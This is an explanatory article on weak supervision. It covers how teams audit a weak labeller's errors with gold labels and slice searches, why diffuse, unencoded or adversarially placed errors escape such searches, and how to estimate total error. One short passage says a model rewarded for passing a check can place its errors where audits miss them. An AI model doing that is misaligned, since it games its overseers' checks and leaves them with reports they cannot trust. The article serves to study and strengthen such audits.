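# Weak-supervisor errors that no slice search can find

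## Weak supervisors, gold labels and error slices

Weak supervision means training a machine-learning model on labels that are plentiful but unreliable. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "complaint" or "not a complaint" for a customer's message, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a tissue image. The labels come from a weak supervisor, which may be a small model, a set of hand-written rules or a person working in a hurry, and a stronger model, called the student, learns from them. To find the supervisor's mistakes, a team usually buys a small number of trusted labels, compares them with the weak ones and looks for groups of inputs on which the supervisor is often wrong. This search tends to find mistakes that are concentrated in such a group, and they are fairly easy to fix. Other mistakes are not concentrated in any group that the search can form, and a supervisor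 can make thousands of them and still pass this check.

### Why strong models learn from weak labels

Teams use weak supervisors partly because they are cheap. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) describes a common recipe in medical imaging. A team prompts a vision-language model to label a large pool of scans at almost no cost per image, adds a few expert labels, and trains a compact network on the mixture. The weak labels helped only while expert labels were scarce. On PatchCamelyon, a collection of tissue images, they made the network worse once there were more than about 100 expert labels.

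Sometimes nobody can supply better labels. No person can reliably judge a million lines of very complicated code, for example, so a human verdict on such work is a weak label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) addresses the prospect of models that outperform their human supervisors, using a small model in place of the human. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, collected its predictions on fresh examples, and trained a much stronger model, the student, on those predictions. They then measured how much of the gap the student closed between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the student typically closed about half of this gap on language tasks. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer,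 students usually closed only about a tenth.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarises the theory that a student inherits the label errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The student can therefore be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, but teams check the labels because they can't count on this filtering.

### What gold labels are for

Gold labels are the small set of labels that a team trusts to be correct. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to take them from domain experts or objective criteria, under well-defined guidelines, and to keep them out of prompts and training data. A supervisor prompted with or trained on the gold labels will look more accurate than it is.

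If the team picks the gold items at random, the share of weak labels that disagree with gold estimates the share of errors in the whole data set. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of statistical findings from machine-annotated text, also supports random sampling. It found that a moderate random sample of human annotations, used alone, kept the risk of false findings low, with a moderate risk of missing real ones. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the gold set across categories, which makes sense when some categories are rare. But a balanced set no longer has the same category proportions as the data, so its error share needs reweighting before it can estimate the total. Experts also make mistakes, and a wrong gold label can make a correct weak label look like an error or hide a real one.

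### Embeddings, slices and the usual repair

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. Similar inputs get similar lists, so one can treat each input as a point in space and look for clusters of nearby points. Two messages about late parcels will normally be close together, and a message about a forgotten password will be farther away.

A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property or lie together in an embedding. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most search methods treat slices either as regions of a representation space or as combinations of predefined attributes. The standard example comes from chest X-rays. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs were using the chest drain, a device that doctors insert as treatment, as a cue. They frequently erred on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma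 and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to motivate slice search, and says a slice should have a high error rate and members that share something a person can understand.

A slice's error rate is judged "high" by its lift, the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it. In their tests on trained models, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted a slice only if accuracy inside it was more than 10 percentage points lower than outside. They studied the errors of finished models, but the same calculation works for a weak supervisor, with its labels in place of the model's predictions.

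The routine that teams build on this has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the weakly labelled inputs and obtain gold labels for it.
2. Mark each weak label in the sample as right or wrong.
3. Group the sample, by cluster or by a known property, and compute the error rate in each group.
4. Take the groups with a large lift and read through them for a common feature.
5. Repair the labels in those groups across the whole data set.

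After finding a slice where the supervisor makes many errors, a team can relabel it by hand, give its examples less weight in training, or correct its labels by rule, for example by reversing yes and no where the supervisor is mostly wrong. The method in *Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) combines several weak sources by dividing the embedding space into non-overlapping regions and estimating each source's accuracy in every region. It can therefore treat a source as reliable in one region and poor in another.

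Some teams judge weak labels one at a time instead of in groups. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network on examples with known answers to predict, from the weak model's internal activations, whether a given weak label is correct, and keeps only the labels with the highest scores. Of the labels it kept, 98% were correct on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but only 69% were correct on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

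### Random and systematic error

Slice repair assumes that errors are concentrated in particular slices of the data, which is true of only some errors. In *how to make better decisions understanding bias vs noise*, Peter Attia repeats an example from an essay by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which a biased scale reads too high on average and a noisy scale gives a different reading each time someone steps on it in quick succession. Averaging twenty readings from the noisy scale gives a good estimate of the person's weight, but averaging doesn't remove the biased scale's error. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the international vocabulary of measurement, similarly defines systematic error as the part that over repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and random error as the part that varies unpredictably.

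A labelling error is systematic if it depends on the input and would recur on similar inputs, as when an annotator labels every message containing "unfortunately" a complaint. Hitting the wrong key by accident is a random error, because nothing about the message would help predict it. Model supervisors make mostly systematic errors. Xu and colleagues point out that a fixed labelling model makes the same error on two X-rays that share the same ambiguous shadow. A systematic error doesn't have to occur every time, however. A supervisor that is wrong on 80% of one group of inputs and 2% of the rest is making systematic errors, even though a fifth of its labels in the first group are right.

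Random errors form no pattern that a slice search could find, and more data will dilute them. The search is meant to find systematic errors, but it misses three kinds.

Diffuse error comes from many weak causes at once. A dozen properties of a message, such as length and misspellings, can each raise the supervisor's error rate slightly. The total error can then be large even though no slice of useful size has a large lift.

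An error is unencoded when it depends on a property that the embedding in use does not capture. An embedding that mainly tracks topic will put a sarcastic message about a late parcel beside a sincere one, so a supervisor that misreads sarcasm will make errors throughout the space. Another embedding might separate the two kinds of message, but a popular general-purpose one is not guaranteed to. *HiBug2* (2025) cites evidence that spaces such as CLIP, a widely used embedding of images and text, are entangled, which makes it difficult to cluster data by the attributes that matter for a particular task.

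An error is adversarially placed when a person or an optimisation process puts it where checks will miss it. A dishonest annotator who knows how the audit works can do this deliberately. A model can do the same without planning to, if training rewards it for passing the check. These errors may also be unencoded, but unlike errors that are only unencoded, they can move when the team changes the check.

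### One labelling job in four versions

Sets of labels with the same error rate can have quite different structure. Burns and colleagues built such sets by flipping enough correct labels to match a weak model's accuracy. In one set they flipped labels at random, in another they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, and in another they flipped the labels of the examples on which the strong model was most confidently correct. Students learned very different things from these sets.

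Suppose a weak supervisor labels 100,000 customer messages as complaint or not, and 10,000 of its labels are wrong. The team draws 1,000 messages at random, has experts give them gold labels, and finds that about 100 of these disagree with the weak labels. An embedding that mostly records topic divides the messages into ten clusters of 10,000, so each cluster contains about 100 gold labels. The example keeps all of this fixed and varies only which messages the weak supervisor mislabels.

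In the clustered version, the supervisor misreads one topic, billing, and mislabels 80% of its 10,000 messages. The other 90,000 messages contain only 2,000 errors, a rate of 2.2%, so the billing cluster's lift is about 78 points. The sample has roughly 80 errors in that cluster and two in each of the others. Relabelling billing by hand removes 8,000 errors and leaves 2% of all labels wrong. Reversing every billing label takes no hand labelling and leaves 4% wrong. Dropping the cluster from training leaves 2.2% of the remaining labels wrong, but the student then sees no billing messages.

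In the diffuse version ten yes/no properties matter, such as whether a message is long or contains a question mark. Each raises the error rate by one point when it is present and lowers it by one point when it is absent. The properties are independent of each other and of topic, and each occurs in half the messages. A message with *k* of the ten therefore has an error rate of

10% + *k* × 1% − (10 − *k*) × 1% = 2*k*%.

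Every cluster has an error rate of about 10%. Splitting the data on any single property gives 11% on one side and 9% on the other, even if the embedding records the property perfectly. The error rate reaches 20% among messages with all ten properties, but there are only about 98 of these, and the gold sample will contain about one. Knowing the causes perfectly would not help much either, because the roughly 5,500 messages with eight or more of the properties contain only about 900 of the 10,000 errors.

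In the unencoded version, the weak supervisor mislabels 80% of 10,000 messages and 2.2% of the rest, as in the clustered version, but the 10,000 are now the sarcastic messages, and sarcasm is equally common in every topic. Each cluster therefore has 1,000 sarcastic messages with 800 errors and 9,000 sincere ones with 200 errors, an error rate of 10%. The gold sample already includes about 100 sarcastic messages, about 80 of them mislabelled, but grouping by topic spreads those 80 across the clusters, with about eight in each.

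In the adversarial version, someone who knows the ten clusters places 1,000 wrong labels in each. It might be an annotator who wants to hide complaints about one branch and spreads the errors evenly so that no topic looks worse than another. The error rate estimated from the random sample is still near 10%, as long as this person can't predict which messages the team will draw.

| Version | Expected errors per 100 gold labels in each cluster | Grouping that would expose the errors |
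|---|---|---|
| Clustered | About 80 in one cluster, 2 in each of the others | The topic clusters themselves |
| Diffuse | 10 in every cluster | None of useful size |
| Unencoded | 10 in every cluster | Sarcastic against sincere |
| Adversarial | 10 in every cluster | Whatever rule the person followed |

Real samples vary around these averages. If the true error rate is 10% in all ten clusters, at least one cluster will show 15 or more errors per 100 gold labels by chance in about half of all samples. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that some of the slices found by slice searches in general reflect noisy failures with no systematic cause. A team facing any of the three even versions may therefore identify a "bad" cluster, and relabelling it would remove about a tenth of the errors.

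## Which errors a slice search can see

Sorting messages by topic is a crude search, and researchers have built much better ones. Every search still requires choosing in advance what the members of a slice can have in common, and that choice determines which errors it can find. As with lift, many of these methods can use the weak labels in place of a classifier's predictions.

### Domino, step by step

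Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, embeds the inputs, divides them into slices and describes each slice in words. It uses an embedding learned from pairs of inputs and text, such as CLIP for photographs, or one trained on X-rays and their radiology reports. The embedding gives an image and a phrase that describes it similar lists of numbers, which helps separate images by properties that people have words for.

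To form the slices, Domino fits a mixture model, a statistical description of the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. For an input with embedding *z*, gold label *y* and weak label *w*, the model computes

Σ over groups *j* of P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × P(*y* | *j*)^γ × P(*w* | *j*)^γ

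and the fitting procedure adjusts 25 groups until the product of these values over all the inputs is as large as it can make it.

The exponent γ trades coherence against error rate. At γ = 0 the labels have no effect, and the groups are clusters of similar inputs that may have ordinary error rates. With a large γ the groups form around combinations such as "gold label complaint, weak label not a complaint", and their members may have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise users to lower it when the slices make no sense and to raise it when the error rates look normal.

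Domino keeps the groups in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. This ranking can leave out a group with as many false complaints as missed ones, because the two mixes are the same. The large γ makes that less likely by pushing the two kinds of mistake into separate groups. To describe a slice, Domino searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches it.

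Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino by planting slices in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare subclasses, some came from a misleading correlation, and some had a share of their training labels flipped. Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, and no earlier method recovered more than 23%. The test measures precision, or whether the inputs that Domino placed most firmly in a slice belonged to the planted one. It doesn't measure how much of the planted slice Domino found, and a team that wants to relabel a slice needs to find all of it.

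Some of the misses may be harmless, because a trained model can have other weak groups that nobody planted, and the search may have found one of those. The researchers therefore also simulated models whose remaining errors were random. For photographs, the simulated model was right 75% of the time outside the planted slice and 40% inside it. Even so, on average only 57% of Domino's ten top-ranked inputs came from the planted slice.

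The choice of embedding made a large difference. In the simulated photograph tests, replacing CLIP with an embedding trained on images alone lowered performance by 9 points, and replacing it with a randomly initialised network lowered it by 23. With trained models, both CLIP and the image-only embedding beat the classifier's own internal activations by nearly 15 points. Similarly, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, found that their audit of a classifier that guesses gender from photographs worked better with an embedding trained without labels than with the classifier's own representation. So a weak supervisor's own activations are probably a poor place to look for its errors, because a model that misreads sarcasm, for example, may not represent sarcasm at all. They are more useful when the supervisor relies on a misleading cue, because it then has to represent the cue.

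Eyuboglu and colleagues found slices hardest to recover when the planted effect was weak. They warn that a tool like theirs could give users "a false sense of security", and recommend ordinary evaluation on a representative, accurately labelled test set as well.

### Other definitions of a coherent slice

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and look for that reason in the training data. An influence function estimates how much removing one training example and retraining the model would change the loss on one test input. Their method, InfEmbed, condenses the influences of all the training examples on a test input into 100 numbers and clusters the test inputs on those numbers, so it can group inputs that look quite different. On photographs from ImageNet, it put vine snakes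 and analogue clocks into one slice. The most harmful training images for this slice all showed clock hands, which the model apparently took for something like a snake.

InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in eight of nine comparisons on planted slices. On a separate synthetic benchmark, it found 91% of the planted slices, compared with 64% for Domino, but 15% of its discoveries were false, compared with 7% of Domino's. InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and training data, so a team cannot run it on a human annotator, a set of rules or a model that it reaches only through an API. It also cannot group errors when each one has its own mixture of causes in the training data. Wang and colleagues add that the test data must contain the kind of error the team is looking for.

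Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define a slice's coherence by whether its members are neighbours. High-dimensional data tends to lie near a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold, and distances along that surface reflect similarity better than straight-line distances do. The researchers approximate the surface by linking each input to its nearest neighbours in a pretrained embedding. A slice is compact if its members are mostly linked to each other. Their method, MCSD, looks for the set of inputs, up to a fixed size, with the highest combined score for loss and number of internal links.

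On planted slices with flipped labels, 61% of MCSD's ten top-ranked inputs were correct, against 52% for Domino. It also works on text. Among online comments, it found a slice of toxic comments that the classifier recognised only 25% of the time, compared with 61% for toxic comments in general. Most comments in the slice supported minority groups. MCSD misses groups of errors whose inputs aren't neighbours, such as sarcastic messages about deliveries, refunds and passwords. It returns its best candidate whether or not the data contains a real error slice, so the team has to check the result on fresh gold labels.

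Other methods begin with a list of named properties. In *HiBug2*, a GPT model names attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, and tags every image with a value for each. A slice is any combination of tags. The search drops combinations with fewer than ten images, and counts each remaining one as an error slice only if performance on it is more than 20 points below the overall level. Combining three attributes at a time, the search returned 1,086 error slices for one classifier of bear photographs.

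*CB-SLICE* works with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts, such as the size of a bird, and bases its answer on those predictions alone. The method clusters misclassified inputs by their predicted concepts. In one test, where the model had to add two handwritten digits, a slice showed that it regularly read a 3 on the right as a 2. The concepts in the paper's tests came mostly from annotations supplied with the datasets. Because the method clusters only errors, every slice has an error rate of 100%, and a team must count the correctly labelled inputs that fit the same description before it can compute a lift.

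Both approaches can find the sarcastic messages only if a person or model lists sarcasm as a property, or if a listed property correlates with it. Otherwise they miss these errors, however accurate the tagging is.

### A search as an audit

All of these searches test whether errors correlate with some property of the input. Kim and colleagues put this in a general form in their work on fairness, which was motivated by the fact that a classifier can be accurate overall and still fail a minority group. They treat an audit as a learning task, in which the auditor gets a small set of trusted labels and tries to learn a function of the input that correlates with the classifier's mistakes.

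Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the weak label for input *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let the residual *r*(*x*) be *e*(*x*) minus the overall error rate. The audit class is the set of functions *c* that the search can test, each giving every input a number between −1 and 1. The search can detect the error only if

|E[*c*(*x*) *r*(*x*)]| > α

for at least one *c* in the class. E is the average over the whole data set, and α is the smallest correlation that the team treats as meaningful.

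Kim and colleagues use a slightly different residual, the prediction minus the true label, which is +1 for a false complaint and −1 for a missed one. These can cancel, so a slice full of both kinds of mistake can look clean. Their algorithm therefore also audits the inputs predicted "yes" and those predicted "no" separately, because all the mistakes within each group have the same sign.

For a single slice, *c* is 1 inside and 0 outside. If the slice holds a share *p* of the data, its error rate exceeds the overall rate by (1 − *p*) × lift, and therefore

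E[*c*(*x*) *r*(*x*)] = *p*(1 − *p*) × lift.

The billing cluster in the clustered version holds a tenth of the messages and has a lift of about 78 points, so the formula gives 0.07. If the threshold α is 0.01, a slice with half the data passes with a lift of up to 4 points, and one with a tenth of the data passes with a lift of up to 11 points. A slice with 1% of the data passes even if every label in it is wrong and every label outside it is right.

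The methods differ in their audit classes. Domino tests roughly oval regions of an embedding, and *HiBug2* tests combinations of tags. Kim and colleagues tried decision trees and ridge regression, which looks for a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that predicts the residual. An empty result from any of these methods means only that it found no function in its class with a correlation above the threshold on the gold sample.

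### Why no audit can test everything

Testing every possible group would be best, but *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is infeasible and proposes testing "computationally identifiable" groups instead. Membership in these groups can be computed from an individual's own data with a procedure of limited complexity, such as a condition on four attributes or a small decision tree. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities are accurate within every such group. For instance, among the people in each group to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% should repay. Allowing more complex procedures protects more groups.

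Some groups can be identified only after the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The mayor could complain that the forecast was far too high for the two sunny days, but nothing set those days apart beforehand, so no forecaster could have treated them differently.

The labelling job has a similar group, "messages that the supervisor mislabelled". Its error rate is 100% in all four versions, so it would be the ideal slice to repair. But unless the errors follow some rule, the team can learn whether a message belongs to the group only by buying a gold label for that message. The team can't infer anything about the other 99,000 messages from a thousand gold labels unless some property links the two sets. Kim and colleagues make the same point about audit classes. Passing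 every possible test would require learning the correct label of every input, which is impossible from a small sample.

In the simplest bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of labels needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of groups, so an audit can cover millions of groups with a moderate number of labels. But if the groups are all the possible subsets of 100,000 messages, the logarithm is proportional to the number of messages, and the bound is useless.

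Finding the right function can take too much computation even with enough labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor for a class of groups is as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class. A weak agnostic learner must find a rule that does somewhat better than chance whenever some rule in the class does well, even if no rule fits the data perfectly. For some classes, nobody knows a fast way to do this.

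Suppose a supervisor mislabels 18% of the messages that have an odd number of properties from a hidden set of twenty, and 2% of the others. Assume again that the properties are independent and each occurs in half the messages. A team that knew the set could find 9,000 of the 10,000 errors in half the data. But any slice that fixes fewer than all twenty properties has an error rate of exactly 10%, so the team can't tell from partial guesses whether it is getting closer. Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise, and every known algorithm for it becomes impractical as the number of candidate properties grows.

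*HiBug2* limits its search by building larger combinations of attributes only from smaller ones that still contain enough images. This made the search over four attributes about 510 times faster than brute force. But the number of possible combinations still grows rapidly with their size. With 72 yes/no attributes, there are about 480,000 combinations of three and about 550 trillion of ten.

### Errors that are independent of the embedding

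More computation and more gold labels both help if the audit class contains a function that correlates with the errors. A short proof shows that the audit class contains no such function in the unencoded version.

Let *Z* be the embedding of a randomly chosen message, and suppose that whether the weak label is wrong is statistically independent of *Z*. A search in this embedding can test only functions of the form *c*(*x*) = *g*(*Z*). For any such function,

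E[*g*(*Z*) *r*] = E[*g*(*Z*)] × E[*r*] = E[*g*(*Z*)] × 0 = 0.

The first step uses the independence, and the second uses the fact that the residual averages zero by definition. The function *g* can be anything, such as membership of a cluster, a regression or the output of a large neural network. More gold labels only bring the estimated correlation closer to its true value of zero. A very flexible *g* can memorise the errors in the gold sample, but the resulting correlation disappears on fresh gold labels.

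The unencoded version meets the proof's assumption if the embedding records only topic, because the error rate depends only on sarcasm, which is equally common in every topic. With 50,000 gold labels instead of 1,000, the ten clusters' measured error rates would be even closer to 10%. Splitting the same labels by sarcasm would reveal the problem, but the team would have to try other embeddings or metadata to find that property.

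A real embedding that mostly records topic will usually carry some trace of tone too, so the errors are only nearly independent of the embedding. The correlation between the errors and any *g* with values between −1 and 1 is then at most the average gap between the error rate at each point of the embedding and the overall rate. If the embedding carries only a faint trace of sarcasm, a slice search can therefore find at most a faint signal. Such traces can still be enough. Kim and colleagues improved accuracy for groups such as black women without giving their auditor race or gender, because other features in the audit data were correlated with both.

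The team can also slice by the weak label, which it already has for every message. A supervisor that takes sarcastic praise literally will miss complaints, so its errors will fall mostly among the messages it labelled "not a complaint". Comparing error rates between the two weak labels would then show a difference, though it wouldn't identify sarcasm as the cause.

Some methods seem to escape the proof because their slices depend on the gold label as well as on the input. Wang and colleagues ran InfEmbed on a classifier of news articles that made 475 errors. Nine of its slices, containing 452 articles in total, had an accuracy of only 3% and held more than 90% of all the errors. But InfEmbed directly uses the gap between the prediction and the gold label, which is large for any confident mistake, so it would separate many wrong answers from right ones even if the errors were random. In one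 of the nine slices, the mistakes may have been in the gold labels, because the articles were about the business affairs of technology companies and either category was reasonable.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found a similar effect in their tests. A baseline that ignored the content of the inputs and sorted them only by true label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model on the slices planted through a correlation. Slices defined by true label and prediction describe errors the team already knows about. To correct the other 99,000 labels, the team needs a description it can apply without a gold label.

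### Errors spread over many properties

The search also fails on the diffuse version. If the embedding records the ten properties, the errors depend on the embedding and the proof doesn't apply, but each property's effect is too small for the search to detect.

A slice defined by one property has an error rate of 11%, compared with 9% outside it. The slice holds half the data, so its correlation with the residual is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, compared with 0.07 for the billing cluster. Each added property raises the slice's error rate by one point but halves its size.

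| Properties that a message must have | Share of messages | Expected number among 1,000 gold labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 2 | 500 | 11% |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 125 | 13% |
| Six | 1 in 64 | 16 | 16% |
| All ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 | 20% |

Only the last row reaches the 10-point lift that Eyuboglu and colleagues required. The rule in *HiBug2* would reject every row, because it requires a 20-point lift and the worst combination is only 10 points above the overall error rate. The last row also has fewer than the ten items the rule requires. More gold labels would fix that shortage, but the row would still miss the 20-point requirement. Lowering that requirement to 1 or 2 points would admit real slices along with many chance ones, unless the gold sample was much larger.

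An audit class that adds up the properties does better. A regression can give each of the ten properties a small positive weight and score messages by how many they have. The 38% of messages with six or more have an error rate of 13.3%, compared with 8.0% for the rest. The correlation for this group is about 0.012, more than twice that of any single property and just above a threshold of 0.01. With enough gold labels, a team could therefore establish that the errors are systematic.

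Fixing these errors would still take a lot of hand labelling. Relabelling those 38,000 messages would remove 5,000 errors, compared with nearly 3,800 for the same number of messages chosen at random.

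## Measuring total error and judging an empty search

A slice search that finds nothing does not show how many errors the labels contain. To judge the result, a team needs to estimate the total error, then work out what share of it lies in the slices it has found.

### Estimating the total from a random sample

In the labelling job, experts give gold labels to 1,000 of the 100,000 messages, and about 100 of these disagree with the weak labels. The estimated error rate is 10%, and its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

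√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 8% to 12%, or 8,000 to 12,000 errors in the full set. The same 1,000 gold labels would give almost the same percentage interval for a set of ten million messages. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many gold labels.

The estimate is equally good in all four versions of the job. A random draw gives every message the same 1% chance of selection, so on average the sample contains 1% of the errors, wherever they are. Yue and Vance (2026) prove a more general result in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of how language models label online comments. If every item's chance of selection is known and above zero, the estimate of a total is right on average for any labeller, even one that knows the gold labels and tries to mislead the audit.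 This holds because only the draw is random, and the labeller can't influence it.

Random sampling doesn't protect against mistakes in the gold labels. If the experts mislabel 2% of messages at random, the expected disagreement rises from 10% to 11.6%.

A total can also be much easier to estimate than its parts. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13% of postings truly have some property and the labeller misses 55% of them. A random sample of 250 postings then contains only about 18 misses. That is enough to estimate a rough overall rate, but dividing the misses into ten groups leaves fewer than two per group on average.

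### Gold labels from suspected regions

A team that suspects the billing messages might buy all 1,000 gold labels there. In the clustered version, this would put the billing error rate at 80%, give or take 2.5 points. It would not measure errors in the other 90,000 messages, which could contain 2,000 errors or 20,000, and buying more billing labels would not help. The same problem arises if the team checks only the labels that the supervisor was least sure of, or only the messages that customers complained about a second time.

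The team can still concentrate its gold labels on billing if it keeps some for everything else and weights the results. Suppose it draws 500 billing messages and 500 others at random. Each billing message in the sample stands for 20 messages, and each of the others stands for 180. In the clustered version, about 400 errors in billing and 11 elsewhere give

400 × 20 + 11 × 180 ≈ 10,000 errors.

The 95% interval is about 8.8% to 11.2%, narrower than a plain random sample of the same size would give. But if the suspicion is wrong and errors are equally common everywhere, the interval widens to about 7.6% to 12.4%, because half of the gold labels went to a tenth of the messages.

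*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) gives the general rule for weighting such samples. Each item's weight is one divided by its probability of selection, and every probability must be known and positive. Very small probabilities produce very large weights, so a single unexpected error can swing the estimate. Yue and Vance's sampling method directs human raters to the comments that matter most for a given statistic. To guard against very large weights, it draws at least a tenth of each batch uniformly at random.

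The same rule applies when a team checks a labeller on a ready-made validation set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with platforms that estimate how often users see forbidden content, where an error on a popular post matters more than an error on an obscure one. It recommends drawing the validation items through the same sampling design as the main estimate and applying the same weights. Otherwise the measured error rates can describe a different mix of posts.

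### How much of the total the slices explain

The next step is to compare the errors inside the slices with the total. In the clustered version, billing has 10% of the messages and 80% of the errors. In the other three versions, any topic cluster has 10% of the messages and 10% of the errors, which is no more than a random tenth of the data would have. It therefore helps to count only the errors in excess of the rate outside the slice. If a slice holds a share *p* of the data, the share of all errors that it explains is

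*p* × lift / overall error rate.

The billing slice explains 0.1 × 0.778 / 0.10, or about 78%, of the errors. A topic cluster in the other versions explains none of them. In the diffuse version, the messages with any one of the ten properties make up half the data and have a lift of 2 points, so that slice explains 10% of the errors.

A team should then repeat the first step on the data outside the slices. In the clustered version, the random sample has about 900 gold labels outside billing, and about 20 of them reveal errors. That is a rate of 2.2%, with an interval from roughly 1.3% to 3.2%, so repairing billing leaves between 1,100 and 2,900 errors in the other topics. After an empty search in any of the other versions, all 10,000 errors remain unexplained.

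Unexplained errors can do harm even when the total error is modest. Yue and Vance compared labels from several language models with the majority votes of human raters on news comments. Claude Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that had no "you" in them, and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as a discussion went on, while the raters' labels showed a slight fall. When Yue and Vance made Haiku and Gemma, an open model from Google, flag the same number of comments, Haiku agreed with the raters better, but only Haiku's labels showed the false rise.

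### Telling a real slice from a lucky one

Only real slices should count towards the explained share, but a search that tests many candidates will usually find some that look bad by chance. A common test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a lift at least as large as the observed one. Researchers often accept a finding if its p-value is below 5%. If there are no real slices, at least one of ten independent candidates will pass 40% of the time. A search like the one in *HiBug2* could form 480,000 combinations of three attributes from 72 attributes, and about 24,000 of them would pass by chance.

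The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of candidates. It makes even one false finding unlikely, but it misses many real slices. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. The team ranks the *L* candidates by p-value, finds the largest rank *r* whose p-value is at most *q* × *r* / *L*, and reports the candidates up to that rank. With 20 candidates and *q* = 10%, the best candidate on its own needs a p-value of 0.5% or less, but if four candidates have p-values of 2% or less, the team can report all four.

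Searches run by language models badly need this kind of check. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in which one language model probes another and reports patterns in its behaviour, such as when it tends to draw right-handed people. The methods relied on the searching model's judgement, without statistical tests. When the researchers tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries, they estimated false discovery rates between about 0.4 and 0.95.

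They then had each method use half of its queries to propose patterns and tested those patterns with the other half. This brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries. The tests used e-values, which work like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. A large e-value is evidence of a real pattern. Unlike p-values, e-values from successive batches can be multiplied, so they suit a team that buys gold labels a few hundred at a time and looks at the results in between. With 20 candidates and a 10% target, a pattern reported alone needs an e-value of at least 200, and four reported together need at least 50 each.

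Madras and colleagues could send the tested model as many fresh queries as their budget allowed. But a labelling team needs expert time for every fresh test, and splitting 1,000 gold labels into 500 for searching and 500 for testing weakens both the search and the test.

### The JANUS study

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a small audit can miss. Their procedure, JANUS, starts from a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, that the auditor fixes before looking at the errors. It divides the examples into a discovery set and a held-out set, and then works as follows:

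1. On the discovery set, compute the lift of each property.
2. Make decoys by picking properties from the list and shuffling their yes/no values across the examples. A decoy covers as many examples as the original, but any lift it has is due to chance.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the expected number of chance selections, judged from the decoys, is at most 10% of the number of real properties selected.
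4. On the held-out set, confirm a selected property only if its lift has the same sign and is at least 10 points in size.

The threshold in step 3 applies to the size of the lift, so JANUS also reports properties that go with fewer errors.

The researchers first tested JANUS on a controlled task with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a renewal code in a packet of linked tables, and some questions needed three lookups while others needed one. It made errors on 65% of the three-lookup questions and 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved the long lookup chain, and the sixth was associated with fewer errors.

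Those five slices overlap, so a team can't add up their shares of the errors. The audit had 160 questions and 58 errors. The long-chain slice contains 52 of the errors, and the other four slices are all subsets of it. Adding the errors in the five slices gives 143, more than twice the actual total.

Repantis and colleagues then audited the same model on the public benchmark MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, and on the shorter questions of LongBench v2, a public benchmark that tests understanding of long documents. Neither JANUS nor standard tests with the same held-out check confirmed anything on either benchmark. A slice search called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, up to 93% on LongBench v2, where the overall error rate was 51%.

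Selection can make a gap in error rates look larger than it is. In a side analysis of LongBench v2 with its own split of the data, questions dense in names of people and things had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest. The p-value was 0.8% for this property tested alone and 28% after correction for the 34 properties tested. On the held-out questions, the gap shrank to 5 points.

The researchers also measured how often JANUS would detect a real pattern. They simulated audits of the same sizes, in which one property, present in half the examples, raised the error rate from a base of 40%.

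| Audit | Questions | Error rate | Properties tested | Confirmed | Chance of confirming a true difference of 5, 10 or 15 points | Difference confirmed about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled task | 160 | 36% | 10 | 6 | 0.9%, 3.3%, 8.7% | 36–37 points |
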